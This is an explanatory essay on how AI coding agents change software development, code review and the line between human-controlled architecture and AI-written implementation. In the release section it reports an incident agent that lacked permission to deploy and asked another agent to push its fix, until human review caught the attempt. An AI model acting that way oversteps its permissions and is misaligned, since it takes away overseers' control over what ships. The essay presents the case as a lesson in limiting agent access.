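# Human architecture and AI-written code: where to draw the line and who is accountable

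## How software is planned, written and reviewed when AI writes the code

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase (all the source code behind a product), edits files, runs tests and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. It is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, running in a loop with programming tools. The model picks an action, such as compiling the code, a tool carries it out, and the output goes back to the model. This repeats until the model treats the task as complete. Agents take on whole tasks, while earlier assistants only suggested the next few lines for a programmer to accept or reject. Agents have spread quickly. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a February 2026 count that found traces of them in between 22% and 29% of some 128,000 active projects on GitHub, the main hosting site for code.

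AI agents write code faster than people can read it. One common response is for developers to keep control of the architecture (the decisions that constrain many parts of a system and are hard to reverse) and leave individual functions to the AI. Whether that is a good division depends partly on how teams make software, who reads what, and why developers started reading each other's code.

### One feature from request to release

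Suppose an online shop's staff issue refunds by hand, and the shop wants to let customers claim them from their order page. In the conventional process described in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), somebody files an issue (a written request in a tracking system), a developer submits code, reviewers comment and approve, the code joins the main codebase and the issue closes. These steps have kept their names, but what people do in them has changed a good deal.

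The initial request has probably changed least, because people still set the goal. When a product manager wrote "customers can get their money back within 30 days", a developer used to ask whether a half-used discount code would be restored too and who would pay the postage. An AI agent given the same vague request can carry on without asking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes how the company uses its Claude models in its own work, treats this as a strength, because Claude can take an underspecified problem and find a method without help. But the shop may then end up with a postage policy that nobody in the business chose.

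Next comes the plan, a description of the intended change that people agree on before the code exists. A developer used to work it out alone or, for a big feature, write a design document for colleagues to critique. For refunds, they would decide where the shop stores a refund, which payment company sends the money, and what happens if that company's reply never arrives. This care had an economic reason. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, the programmer Willison (2026) cites a talk by the design leader Jenny Wen, who said that handing engineers the wrong design is a catastrophe if they are going to spend three months building it.

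The agent can now draft the plan, and the developer corrects it. In the workflow Anthropic recommends for Claude Code, its coding agent, the agent first reads the code without changing anything, then drafts a plan for the developer to edit and approve, and only then writes code. Anthropic adds in its training material that the plan should list the files to change, the order of the work and the tests that will verify it. The developer should also ask which step is riskiest and which options Claude passed over, until an engineer who never saw the conversation could build the feature from the plan alone.

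In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, writes that agents can produce several prototypes of a major feature within hours, which makes detailed architectural review before coding less critical. This is in tension with the idea that people should keep control of architecture. The less work it takes to build something, the weaker the case for a long argument beforehand, although some decisions, such as where the shop keeps its payment records, remain hard to undo once real customers depend on them.

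Writing the code used to take a developer days of typing and small decisions, such as how to round a third of £10, and making those decisions taught the developer how the feature worked. With an agent, the developer describes the task, waits, looks at the result and redirects the agent. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an extreme case at OpenAI, where a team built and shipped an internal product over five months without writing any of the code, tests or documentation by hand. Lopopolo estimates that this took about a tenth of the time that writing it by hand would have taken. Agents still fail, however. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude model.

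A test is a short program that runs part of the system on known inputs and checks the result. For example, a test might check that the refund function returns £20 when a customer sends back half of a £40 order. Developers used to write the tests for their own features, or put them off. Agents now write many of them in the same session as the code. Milanese and colleagues compared 114,134 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) from 391 Java projects, merged between January 2025 and April 2026. The odds that a pull request included changes to tests were 1.65 times higher when an agent had taken part, comparing pull requests of the same size within the same project.

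The kind of testing work differed as well. Changes with an agent's involvement added new tests more often, but the odds that they modified an existing test were only 0.70 to 0.76 times those for human-authored changes. Adding a test is fairly self-contained, whereas modifying one requires knowing what it was for. The shop might have an old test which checks that the total of a paid order never changes. Refunds break it. Somebody has to work out whether the test is out of date or has just caught a real mistake, and so far people seem to do relatively more of that work than agents. (The comparison is observational, and the size of the differences varied a lot between projects.)

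When the code and tests are ready, they go into a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review before it joins the main codebase. The main part is the "diff", a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. The developer used to open the pull request and explain in a paragraph why the change was needed, but an agent can now do both. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reports that GitHub counted more than 17 million pull requests from agents in June 2026, and distinguishes five jobs that a pull request does at once. A pull request groups changes for merging, gives reviewers a place to comment, preserves the reasons for a change, records who proposed and who approved it, and lets outsiders contribute.

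Some teams have started to work without it. Zed, a maker of programming tools, has moved one of its projects to a system in which developers review changes inside their conversations with agents. But Treude and Baltes looked at 50 documents about such alternatives and found no replacement shown to do all five jobs.

In code review, a colleague reads the diff, asks for corrections and approves the change. At Anthropic, several agents now examine each pull request first, each checking for something narrow, such as one class of security flaw. Clinton reports that the company reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code, and that people check a sample of the changes Claude approves by itself, weighted towards the riskier ones. Under rules like these, a person would presumably still review the function that refunds customers, but might not review the wording of the email telling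 them a refund is on its way.

The last stage is release, when the feature goes live and somebody watches for errors. An on-call developer used to do this. At Anthropic, an agent now reads the logs when an alarm goes off, looks for the cause, drafts the incident report and sometimes writes a fix, though it has no permission to deploy one. After one model upgrade, this agent messaged a second Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human review step caught the attempt. Clinton's lesson was to limit what an agent can access and do, and not to rely on its instructions or on beliefs about what a model can do.

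### What code review is for

In code review, someone or something other than the author examines a pull request before it merges. The obvious purpose is to find faults, such as a refund button that pays twice if the customer clicks twice. Review also has other purposes, so choosing a reviewer is harder than picking whoever or whatever finds the most faults for the money.

In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) studied code review at Google through 12 interviews, a survey with 44 responses and the logs of about nine million changes from 2014 to 2016. They also interviewed the early employee who had introduced the practice, mainly to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. Google was then moving from quick research prototypes to a product that future engineers would have to maintain. The employee also wanted more than one person to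 know each piece of code, so that the knowledge stayed when people left. Finding bugs was welcome but less important. When asked about a specific recent review, only 2 of the 44 survey respondents said that the comments had found a bug.

That last number supports only limited conclusions because the sample is small, many of the changes were tiny, and automated checks had already removed some faults before a person looked. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli found that developers and managers at Microsoft named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. The reviews dealt with defects less than people expected, but they also had other benefits.

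One of those purposes is sharing knowledge. Sadowski and colleagues found that developers in their first year at Google typically got more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, and that developers reviewed many files they had never edited. Sharing knowledge becomes more important when agents write the code. When a developer writes the refund code and a colleague reviews it, two people know how refunds work. If an agent writes it instead, the reviewer may be the only person who has read it, and if the reviewer is also an agent, it may be that nobody has.

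Code review also records who agreed to what. In a book chapter on its review practice, Google describes three approvals that almost every change needs. Another engineer confirms that the code is correct and understandable. An owner of that part of the codebase confirms that the change belongs there and that the team can maintain it. Someone with a qualification in the programming language confirms that the style is consistent. One person can often give all three approvals. Years later, anyone at the company can look up the review and see who approved the change and what they discussed.

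The owner's approval at Google is a precedent for the proposal that people should look after the architecture. Owners could concentrate on whether a change suited their part of the system, which is roughly the role that developers would now keep. They didn't have to attend to every line because another engineer had already gone through the code. The precedent gives weaker support to a process without that engineer.

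Before AI wrote the code, review was already quick and involved little line-by-line debate. In the Google study, the median change was 24 lines long and had one reviewer, the whole process took a median of under four hours, and most changes drew no comment beyond the approval. Developers spent about three hours a week on review. The process worked (every survey respondent called review valuable), but the changes were small and had human authors who could explain what they had written.

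### Vibe coding and professional use of agents

Some people don't read the AI's code at all. Andrej Karpathy, an experienced programmer, coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 to describe accepting every change, pasting error messages back to the AI, and trying to "forget that the code even exists". Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, defines the term by not looking at the code. A vibe coder tells the AI what to build, tries the result and asks for changes. People who cannot program can work this way. Fowler recommends it for disposable software with a small audience who understand the risks, because the results often have problems with security, correctness and maintenance.

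A vibe coder building the shop's refund feature would click the button, see the money go back, and release the feature. They would notice the double-click fault only if they happened to click twice.

Fowler uses a separate term, agentic programming, for letting agents write all the code while still reviewing it and caring about its internal structure. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers enjoyed working with agents but steered them with plans and close supervision, and refused to let them drive the design. They kept control partly because they felt responsible for products with real users, and partly for practical reasons. Agents lacked the developers' knowledge of the codebase, which led to frustrating rounds of correction, and failures in an unfamiliar field could take a long time to sort out. These practical reasons may have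 weakened since. Anthropic says its staff have had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less often over the past year.

The distinction can blur as agents improve, as Willison's experience shows. Willison had long insisted on it, and still calls vibe coding "grossly irresponsible" when the software is for other people. Yet in May 2026 Willison admitted to no longer reviewing every line that agents wrote, even for production systems, because they kept getting routine jobs right. Willison compares this to a large company, where developers use another team's image-resizing service after reading its documentation, and open the code only when something breaks. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but, as Willison concedes, the other team has a reputation to lose and the agent doesn't. Willison also worries that each time unreviewed code works, it becomes easier to trust an agent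 at the wrong moment.

### How much code agents now write

Anthropic reports that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. It also reports that its engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

Anthropic is reporting on itself here, and it sells the tool. The 80% is a share of the lines that reach production, as far as the company can trace who wrote them. The baseline for the eightfold figure is inconsistent. In one place Anthropic compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2021 to 2025, in another with 2024 alone, and output per engineer had already begun to climb in 2025. More importantly, lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 of its research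 staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, which the company thought somewhat high. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates that coding agents have at least doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa's colleagues disagree about the assumptions.

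The volume of code still matters for review, even where it overstates the code's value, because reviewers have to read verbose lines as well as useful ones. If Google's three hours of review a week grew eightfold and people read no faster, they would become about 25 hours. This estimate is crude because it combines figures from two companies a decade apart, but it suggests why Anthropic now describes human review as a bottleneck. If nobody can read all the code, the question is what a person must still decide and read.

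## What separates architecture from implementation

Developers who want to keep control of a system's architecture need some way of recognising it. Under the definition used so far, architectural decisions constrain many parts of a system and are hard to reverse. These properties usually go together, but a decision can have one without the other. An online shop's brand colour appears on every page, yet a developer can change it in a minute if one setting controls it. The shop can't easily get a refund back once it has been sent, even though the function that sends refunds may sit in a single file. Programmers have disagreed about where architecture ends and implementation begins since at least 1972, and they classify the same piece of code differently depending on where they draw the line.

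### Cost of change

Martin Fowler's 2003 column "Who Needs an Architect?" grew out of an email exchange with Ralph Johnson, a computer scientist who disliked the usual definitions of architecture. One of them equates architecture with a system's fundamental organisation, or the way its highest-level components fit together. Fowler recalls in *Software Architecture Guide* that Johnson objected that nobody has an objective way to decide what is fundamental or high-level. Johnson preferred to define architecture as the expert developers' shared understanding of the design. He also defined it as the decisions you wish you could get right early in a project.

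*Fowler on Architecture* (Brodwall, 2003) reproduces a passage in which Fowler says people want to get some decisions right early because they expect them to be hard to change. By this test, a decision is architectural if people perceive it as hard to change. In another extract in the same piece, Johnson sees no theoretical reason for anything in software to be hard to change. He says developers can make any one aspect easy to change, but don't know how to do so for every aspect at once. *Irreversibility breeds complexity* (Column2, 2006) quotes Fowler's conclusion that architects should look for ways to make decisions reversible, so that less of the system counts as architecture.

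Coding agents complicate this test because they make rewriting easy. If an agent can move the shop's order pages to a different web framework in an afternoon, the choice of framework may no longer be architectural. In *The Phoenix Architecture*, the programmer Chad Fowler (2026) expects developers to discover how much of what they called architecture was merely hard to change, and expects the architecture that remains to matter more. That seems right. Even after an easy rewrite, the shop still has three years of customer records in an awkward format, and other companies' programs still rely on its data.

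### What a module hides

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) starts from how developers divide up the work. He defines a module as an assignment of responsibility and a "system level" decision as one that affects more than one module.

Parnas's example is a small indexing program that takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line ("the cat sat", "cat sat the", "sat the cat") and prints them all in alphabetical order. He divided it into modules in two ways. The first design has a module for each step (reading, rotating, sorting and printing), but these modules all depend on the details of how the text is stored in memory. In the second design, each module hides a design decision from the others. For example, a storage module holds the text, and the rest of the program can use it to get the third character of the second word of line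 five without depending on where that character is stored.

Parnas then listed decisions that were likely to change and asked which modules each change would affect. A new input format affects one module in either design. A new way of storing the lines affects every module in the step-by-step design, but only the storage module in the other. Switching between storing the rotations in full and keeping only an index of them affects three modules in the step-by-step design and one in the other.

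So a decision is architectural if reversing it would mean changing more than one module, and implementation if only one would have to change. The classification depends on how the developers have divided the system, since the storage format was architectural in one design and not in the other.

Parnas also pointed out that the two designs could produce identical programs once assembled. They differ only for the people who understand and change them. This matters for AI-written code because a test that only runs the program cannot detect that a module has stopped hiding its design decision. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) applies the principle to agents and warns that their code doesn't automatically respect hidden design decisions.

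### Locality and intension

Cost and reach are both matters of degree. In *Architecture, Design, Implementation* (2003), Eden and Kazman looked for a difference in kind. They represent a program as parts, such as classes and methods, and relations between them, such as "this method calls that one". They classify statements about programs by two criteria.

Under the locality criterion, a statement is local if adding code to a program that satisfies it can never make it false. Under the intension criterion, a statement is intensional if it has infinitely many possible instances, and extensional otherwise. For example, "any class that inherits from another class" is intensional, while a statement about two named classes is extensional.

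| Level | Intension | Locality | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Intensional | Non-local | Only the payments module may contact the payment company |
| Design | Intensional | Local | The program contains a family of payment classes with a matching family of refund classes |
| Implementation | Extensional | Local | The method `refundCard` calls the method `sendPayment` |

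Describing an addition that would break a rule is enough to show that the rule is non-local. Eden and Kazman do this for layered architecture, in which each part may depend only on parts in its own layer or a lower one. Any program that obeys this rule would break it if a new element in a low layer depended on a higher layer. Eden (2024) later described architectural statements as those that a program can violate by growing.

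The Law of Demeter, a rule that limits which objects a method may send messages to, began as a design guideline, but it counts as architectural because new code anywhere can break it. The statement "tasks A and B run on the same machine" is local, although developers often call such statements architectural. It would become architectural if it were generalized to all tasks of a certain type.

The criteria are exact, but they don't measure importance. A rule that every class name must start with a capital letter is intensional and non-local, yet few people would want a senior developer to spend much time on it.

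### The objection that code is design

In *What Is Software Design?*, Reeves (1992) argued that programmers are designers and don't merely build what others have designed. In other branches of engineering, a finished design is a document from which a separate team can manufacture the product without further help. In software, he argued, only the source code meets this standard. The compiler does the manufacturing at almost no cost, and everything before it is design, including coding and testing.

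Reeves therefore concludes that no level of a design is more important than the others, and that a mistake in the smallest module can be as fatal as one at the top. Details also tend to disrupt the larger plan. On one of Reeves's projects, developers found that part of module A depended on the timing of module B, but the design hid the inside of A so thoroughly that they could not call B at the right moment. It was too late to change the boundary, so they added fixes inside A until each new fix was likely to break an older one. Eventually management let them change the design, but only after they volunteered to work unpaid overtime.

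The objection is a strong argument against treating an agent as a builder who follows an architect's drawings. An agent that writes functions is designing, and it may run into a fact that shows the architecture is wrong. But Reeves also wrote that software badly needs good top-level design, because it makes the detailed design easier. Calling something "implementation" is no evidence that a mistake there would be harmless, though the objection doesn't show that a person has to write or read every function.

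### Planning and architecture

Planning is a stage of work, while architecture is a kind of decision that a developer can make at any stage. Developers often confuse the two, partly because both tend to come before the code. Eden (2005) gives advice about when to make decisions, recommending that developers make "strategic" ones, such as the choice of an application framework, early in development and leave "tactical" ones, which have local effects, until later.

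Suppose the refund function rounds a third of £10 the wrong way. An agent might propose to find the function, change the rounding, add a test and run the other tests. These steps are all local, so a developer who approves them has controlled the plan without making a decision about the architecture. A pull request can also contain an architectural decision that wasn't in the plan. For example, the plan may be only to let customers see the status of their refund, but halfway through the coding the agent adds a new database table that three other parts of the shop come to rely on.

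### Five hard cases

The refund feature offers several decisions that are hard to place.

The first is a retry loop. The shop asks the payment company to refund £40 and gets no reply, so the code sends the request again. If the original request had gone through, the customer receives £80. Attaching the same reference number to both requests is a small fix that lets the payment company recognise the repeat. The loop sits inside one function, and no other module depends on how it works.

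A cache stores recent answers under labels called keys so that the program needn't work them out again. If the key for a refund page contains the page's address but not the customer's identity, the next customer to open that page may see somebody else's refund. Again, the fix is perhaps one word long. *Context Before Code* (2026), a report on building two systems by vibe coding, describes similar trouble with keeping customers' data apart and controlling who could see what, both of which required systematic auditing and manual enforcement.

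On the day the agent adds a new outside dependency, such as a currency conversion library, removing it takes minutes. A year later, forty files may use it. The choice of library is still implementation by the module test if all of them reach it through one of the shop's own modules, but it has become architectural if each file calls the library directly.

A change to the database schema, the definition of what the tables contain, looks like the clearest case of architecture, since live data is hard to convert and deleted data may be gone for good. Yet pragdave (2003), in *First Kill the Architects*, reports that Martin Fowler used schemas as an example when describing how an architect should make everything easy to change. By the module test, the schema is architectural only if several modules read the tables. And "the refunds table has a column for the amount" is extensional and local, so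 by the criteria of Eden and Kazman it is implementation. (They designed their criteria for classes and methods, so this stretches them a little.)

A slow but correct sorting function is the easiest of the five. It puts a customer's refunds in date order, and a developer can replace it without anyone else noticing. Reeves would add that it could still bring down the page for a business customer with a million orders.

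| Decision | Hard to change? | Affects several modules? | Intensional and non-local? | Could a mistake do serious harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loop that can refund twice | No | No | No, but it breaks a rule that is | Yes |
| Cache key without the customer's identity | No | No, unless modules share the cache | No, but it breaks a rule that is | Yes |
| New outside dependency | More so as its use spreads | Only if several modules call it directly | No, but a rule about who may use it is | Yes |
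| Database schema change | Usually | Only if several modules read the tables | No, but a rule about who may read them is | Yes |
| Slow but correct sorting function | No | No | No | Occasionally |

The tests all give the same answer only for the sorting function. Their results differ most for the schema, which developers would probably be quickest to call architectural. Anyone who plans to keep the architecture and delegate the rest should worry that the retry loop and the cache key normally count as implementation, even though the retry loop can send money twice and the cache key can expose private data.

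Rules such as "no order is ever refunded twice" and "no customer ever sees another customer's data" apply to all of a shop's software, and new code anywhere can violate them. A developer in charge of the architecture would be the right person to state those rules, but stating them doesn't ensure that each function obeys them.

### How an architecture changes without a decision

Software engineers use the terms architectural drift and erosion when a system moves away from the design its developers intended. This can happen without any single change looking wrong. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which all access to the database is supposed to go through one layer of the program. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue with a cache. The agent adds one but bypasses that layer, filling the cache by querying the database directly from the code that handles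 web requests. The pages load faster, the tests pass, and the diff shows only an import and a query.

The same could happen to the shop's rule that only the payments module contacts the payment company. The module can't yet handle partial refunds, so an agent has the refund function call the payment company directly. Next month, another agent builds a tool for the support desk and copies that function because it works. Then somebody wants a nightly report of failed refunds, and the report contacts the payment company too. Each change is short and does its job, but switching to a new payment company now means changing four modules instead of one. By the module test, a hidden decision has become architectural, though nobody decided that it should.

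People cause drift as well. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, cite an industrial study in which developers had removed fewer than half of the detected violations after four months. Architects in the study often changed the model of the system instead of the code. Agents might make drift worse because they start each session with no memory of the project and produce code quickly. The evidence on whether they do is mixed so far.

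### Evidence of drift in agent-written code

The best evidence about structure comes from *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026), which compared 74 open-source Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that had not, following each for up to 13 months. It counted "architectural smells", which are suspicious patterns of dependency, such as two packages that depend on each other. The projects with agents grew 12.8% more in lines of code, but their number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 8% fewer to 11% more). Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, though only because the projects had more lines.

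This counts against the idea that agents quickly wreck the structure of a codebase, but it covers only the first six months after adoption and only established projects, where an agent has a structure to imitate. The measure also doesn't account for what the developers intended. For example, a refund function that contacts the payment company directly creates no cycle, so it may not count as a smell.

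Ghimire and Damian come closer to measuring intent. Many projects now contain instruction files that agents read at the start of every session, and some of these include rules about which parts of the code may use which others. The researchers turned 184 such rules into automatic checks. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) when they were written, usually because of older code, and nearly all of those stayed broken. An agent working in such a project sees code that contradicts the rules it was given. Among 7,480 later commits (saved sets of changes), 0.29% of those with visible agent involvement introduced a new violation, compared with 0.16% of the others. The difference is not statistically significant, and there were only 14 new violations in total.

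The evidence for duplication is stronger. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports an average redundancy score of 0.29 for agents' pull requests and 0.15 for people's, although simpler measures of the code differed little. Agents also removed fewer lines. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend the same program, measures how much of the program's complexity is in functions that already have many branches, because agents tend to patch new logic into existing functions instead of writing separate ones. Damage inside functions also appears in real projects. Larsen and Moghaddam cite work by He and colleagues on 806 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor, where warnings from automatic checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%.

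Larsen and Moghaddam suggest, as an untested explanation, that AI tools write more complicated code within modules while respecting the boundaries between them. Duplication might also be part of the explanation. Suppose the rule that customers have 30 days to claim a refund appears in two functions, because an agent wrote the second without finding the first. The shop now has to edit both functions to change the rule. If they belong to different modules, the rule is an architectural decision by the module test. But neither function depends on the other, so a tool that looks for bad dependencies finds nothing. A codebase could therefore become harder to change without any increase in its count of smells.

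Results are less reassuring for software that agents build from scratch. *AI-Generated Smells* (2026), which examined both small programming tasks and complex systems generated by agents, found that more capable models wrote more bloated and more tightly connected code, and that detailed prompts didn't prevent it. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports better results from instructions. When the model Sonnet 4.6 received only a list of features, it built a working system with every required route, but put the logic in a flat set of handlers around one shared data store. When it also received a prose description of the intended architecture, its average score from a judge rose from 5.1 to 8.4 out of 10, with almost no change in computation, measured in tokens. The experiment had only three runs of each kind, and part of the gap arose because the agent lost marks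 for not following an architecture it hadn't been given. Still, the experiment shows that an agent with no instructions about structure will choose a structure anyway.

Small differences in a request may also affect that choice. In *Architecture Without Architects*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts. The results ranged from 141 lines in two files to 827 lines in six files with a database. Some of this variation comes from the agent following instructions, since the prompts asked for noticeably different things (one listed tools the chatbot should be able to use). *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) tested the effect on two architectures and found that prompt wording changed the structure of only one, while an AI reviewer changed both.

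Drift is real, but nobody has yet shown that agents damage the dependencies of established projects faster than people do. There is considerably stronger reason to worry about duplicated and tangled code.

### What can mark the line in advance

A team that wants to apply the line to thousands of pull requests needs a marker it can check before anyone reads the code in depth. Size is the most convenient marker and probably the worst. The faulty retry loop and the cache key each take only a line or two. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests tend to be smaller and touch fewer files than people's, so a rule that flagged large changes would flag people's more often. It would also miss drift that builds up through many small changes.

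File location works better. Schema definitions, lists of outside dependencies and payment code are usually in known places, and a program can flag any change to them. Teams also seem able to keep records of these locations accurate. Ghimire and Damian estimate that only 2.2% of the references to files and folders in agents' instruction files were actually wrong, compared with the 18% of dependency rules that the code already broke. But location fails when code is in the wrong place. In the caching example, the database query was in the web-request code, outside the layer a reviewer would have been guarding.

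Reach, meaning how many other parts a decision constrains, comes closest to what people mean by architecture. It covers the module test directly, and it fits non-local rules, which constrain code that nobody has written yet. It also underlies the proposal to let agents work freely on parts of a program that nothing else depends on. But reach is often invisible in a diff. For example, a reviewer can't see from a new 30-day check that the same check exists elsewhere. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that reviewers direct both human and agent authors to code outside the change more often in larger projects, so the difficulty isn't specific to AI.

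Reversibility is the best guide to harm, provided that a team asks whether both the code and its effects can be undone. Anyone can delete a bad retry loop in seconds, but the shop has to ask customers to return the extra money, and if a stranger has seen someone else's refund page, the shop can't undo that. As agents make code easier to rewrite, teams will learn less from asking whether the code can be undone, and the reversibility of its effects will matter relatively more.

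A team can therefore draw much of the line in advance by requiring a person to decide on schema changes, new outside dependencies, changes to what a module exposes, and the rules that every part must follow. It cannot list every local detail that might break one of those rules and, as Reeves's colleagues learned, it cannot discover from a plan that a boundary is in the wrong place. Reach is the best marker of what is architectural, but a team that reviewed changes by reach alone would miss the double refund.

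## Four views of what a developer must control

Developers who work with agents every day disagree about what a person has to control. Some decide the architecture themselves and leave the rest to agents. Others read every change before it merges. A few read no code at all and focus on setting goals and checks. A newer view is that a wrong design matters less than it used to, because an agent can build another one within a day.

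### Keeping the architecture and delegating the rest

Sozai's *Vibe coding in prod* is the transcript of a 2025 talk by Erik Schluntz, who researches coding agents at Anthropic. Claude wrote all his code for two months while his broken hand was in a cast. He argues from the length of the tasks AI could complete, which had reached about an hour and was doubling every seven months. A developer can keep up with an hour's worth of code. But if the trend continued, agents would complete eight-hour tasks 21 months later and 40-hour tasks in a little over three years, and a developer who insisted on following each step would delay the work.

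Schluntz therefore advises developers to forget that the code exists, but not that the product exists. He points out that managers have always checked results without following the work behind them. A chief technology officer can write acceptance tests for a specialist's work, and a chief executive can spot-check the parts of the accounts they understand.

He makes an exception for technical debt, meaning shortcuts and tangles that make code harder to change later. People can't see it when they use the product, and Schluntz knows of no way to measure it without reading the code. He would confine it to leaf modules, the parts of a program that no other part depends on, so that any mess an agent makes stays there. He still wants engineers to understand the core deeply, because they will keep changing it and building on it. Jinks, in *From code writers to system designers and verifiers*, gives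 the example of a web application whose developers control the shared design system and component library, while an AI writes separate features that use them.

The rule is easy to apply, since a program can list which modules depend on which. But a module stops being a leaf once something depends on it. If somebody's nightly report reused the code from the shop's refund page, the page would no longer be a leaf, and nobody would have reviewed its code for that purpose.

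Schluntz's main example is a 22,000-line change to Anthropic's software for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. Claude wrote most of it. People spent days working out the requirements and guiding Claude. Most of the change was in leaf modules that the team didn't expect to alter soon. jc-aiwiki, a set of notes on the talk, adds that people heavily reviewed the parts they did expect to extend. For the rest, they ran stress tests and designed the system so that a person could easily check its inputs and outputs. Schluntz says this saved about a week and made the team more willing to attempt big features.

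So a careful team can merge a large change without reading all of it. This example doesn't show how often that goes well, since it is one change, which Schluntz chose for a talk about his employer's product. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the system ran entirely offline, which made the team very confident that the change posed no security problem. The shop's refund feature, by contrast, is online, handles personal data and sends money. Asked about products for people who can't program, Schluntz liked the idea of platforms that supply ready-made payment parts and leave only the user interface to the AI.

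For the refund feature, a developer following this advice would spend 15 or 20 minutes exploring the code with the agent and putting the information the agent needs into a plan. They would decide where the shop stores refunds and read any change to the payments module, then leave the order page and the email to the agent. Schluntz also likes to ask for three simple end-to-end tests, one for the case where everything works and two for different errors, and often reads them before any other code.

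A person would review the retry loop if the agent put it in the payments module. If the agent put it in a refund function that nothing else depends on, it would count as part of a leaf and no one would read it. The three tests would pass unless one of them covered a missing reply. jc-aiwiki avoids this by treating anything that touches logins, payments, secrets or user data as core code, wherever it sits. This is sensible, but it draws the line by possible harm instead of by what depends on the code.

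### The argument in five premises

The case for keeping the architecture and delegating the rest depends on five premises:

1. Developers can tell architecture apart from implementation.
2. People cannot read all the code well.
3. Faults in the code that nobody reads stay contained, or something else catches them.
4. Whoever decides the architecture understands enough of the system.
5. Deciding and understanding at that level is enough to be accountable for the system.

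If all five premises are true, a developer can be accountable for what the system does without reading its implementation. The first premise makes it possible to say where the developer can stop reading, and the second gives a reason to stop. The third is about whether customers will be safe. The last two are about the developer, who might keep customers safe through good tests but still be unable to explain the system.

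The third premise combines a claim about technical debt with a claim about faulty behaviour. Schluntz's leaf modules keep technical debt from spreading, because tangled code in one of them affects only the people who edit it. But they don't limit the harm from faulty behaviour. If the refund function pays twice, the shop loses the extra £40 no matter how few modules depend on that function.

Faults can also arise between features. In *What Building With Claude Actually Looks Like*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes two features that Claude built separately. Each worked by itself, but together they broke the way the system passed on users' credentials, and some internal calls failed. A reviewer who read either feature alone could reasonably have approved it. Meiklejohn concludes that people still have to deal with such bugs, because finding them requires understanding the whole system.

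The fourth premise depends on what deciding the architecture involves. For Schluntz, it includes reading the core code. *Humans Architect The System, AI Writes The Code* (Stack, 2026) describes a five-person company where it mostly means writing rules. Agents write all the code, and the company refuses pull requests written by people. One agent drafts a plan, another criticizes it for up to five rounds, and a person settles any remaining disagreements. The finished change must pass five automated checks, including code review, security and user experience, and can then merge automatically. In 30 days the company shipped 217 issues, and the median time from sorting an issue to shipping it was 1.6 hours.

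The speed figures are impressive, but they don't measure how well anyone at the company understands the result. Stack relies on the gates, so the person who sets the architecture may never see whether the code follows it. Ghimire and Damian found that code can break architectural rules from the day developers write them down.

In *Why Software Factories Fail*, Horthy (2026) argues that developers should specify more detail than the architecture. Two developers can agree which components exist and what passes between them, and still leave open the types, the method signatures and the order in which functions call each other. Horthy wants people to settle these before an agent starts, and estimates that half an hour of planning can save hours of review. He bases this estimate on experience, not measurement, and his company, HumanLayer, sells software for this kind of planning. For refunds,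 the architecture might be "the order page sends a refund request to the payments module". Horthy would also want to see that the request carries a reference number, which prevents the double payment.

### Whether agents are like compilers

Schluntz's favourite analogy is with compilers, which turn source code into instructions a machine can run. He supposes that early users read these instructions to check them. They had to stop as programs grew, and today most developers never look at the instructions. On this analogy, reading an agent's code is a habit from the early days of a tool.

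Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, rejects the comparison between language models and compilers in *I still care about the code* (2025). A compiler turns structured input into repeatable, predictable output, whereas a language model infers what somebody probably wanted. Böckeler adds that if developers constrained a model until its output was nearly always the same, the input might no longer be ordinary language.

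Compilers are more repeatable than agents, but a more important difference is that source code already specifies what the program must do. Anyone can therefore work out whether a compiler's translation is right, and few developers would mind if the compiler chose at random among correct ones. An instruction to an agent such as "Customers can get their money back within 30 days" doesn't specify who pays the postage or what happens when the payment company fails to reply. Many programs fit that sentence, including some that refund a customer twice. The agent has to choose among them, so Reeves's argument that coding is design applies to agents but not to compilers.

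The analogy therefore supports the second premise better than the third. People do stop reading when there is too much to read, but compiler users also had an exact standard for a correct result.

### Reading every change

Matteo Collina maintains several widely used open-source projects and chairs the technical steering committee of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. In *The Human in the Loop* (2026), Collina describes giving almost every new issue to an AI first, including security vulnerabilities, and shipping dozens of fixes this way within a few months. But Collina reviews every line that ships, and for a security fix checks whether the tests pass, whether the change fixes the vulnerability, and whether the AI missed an unusual case.

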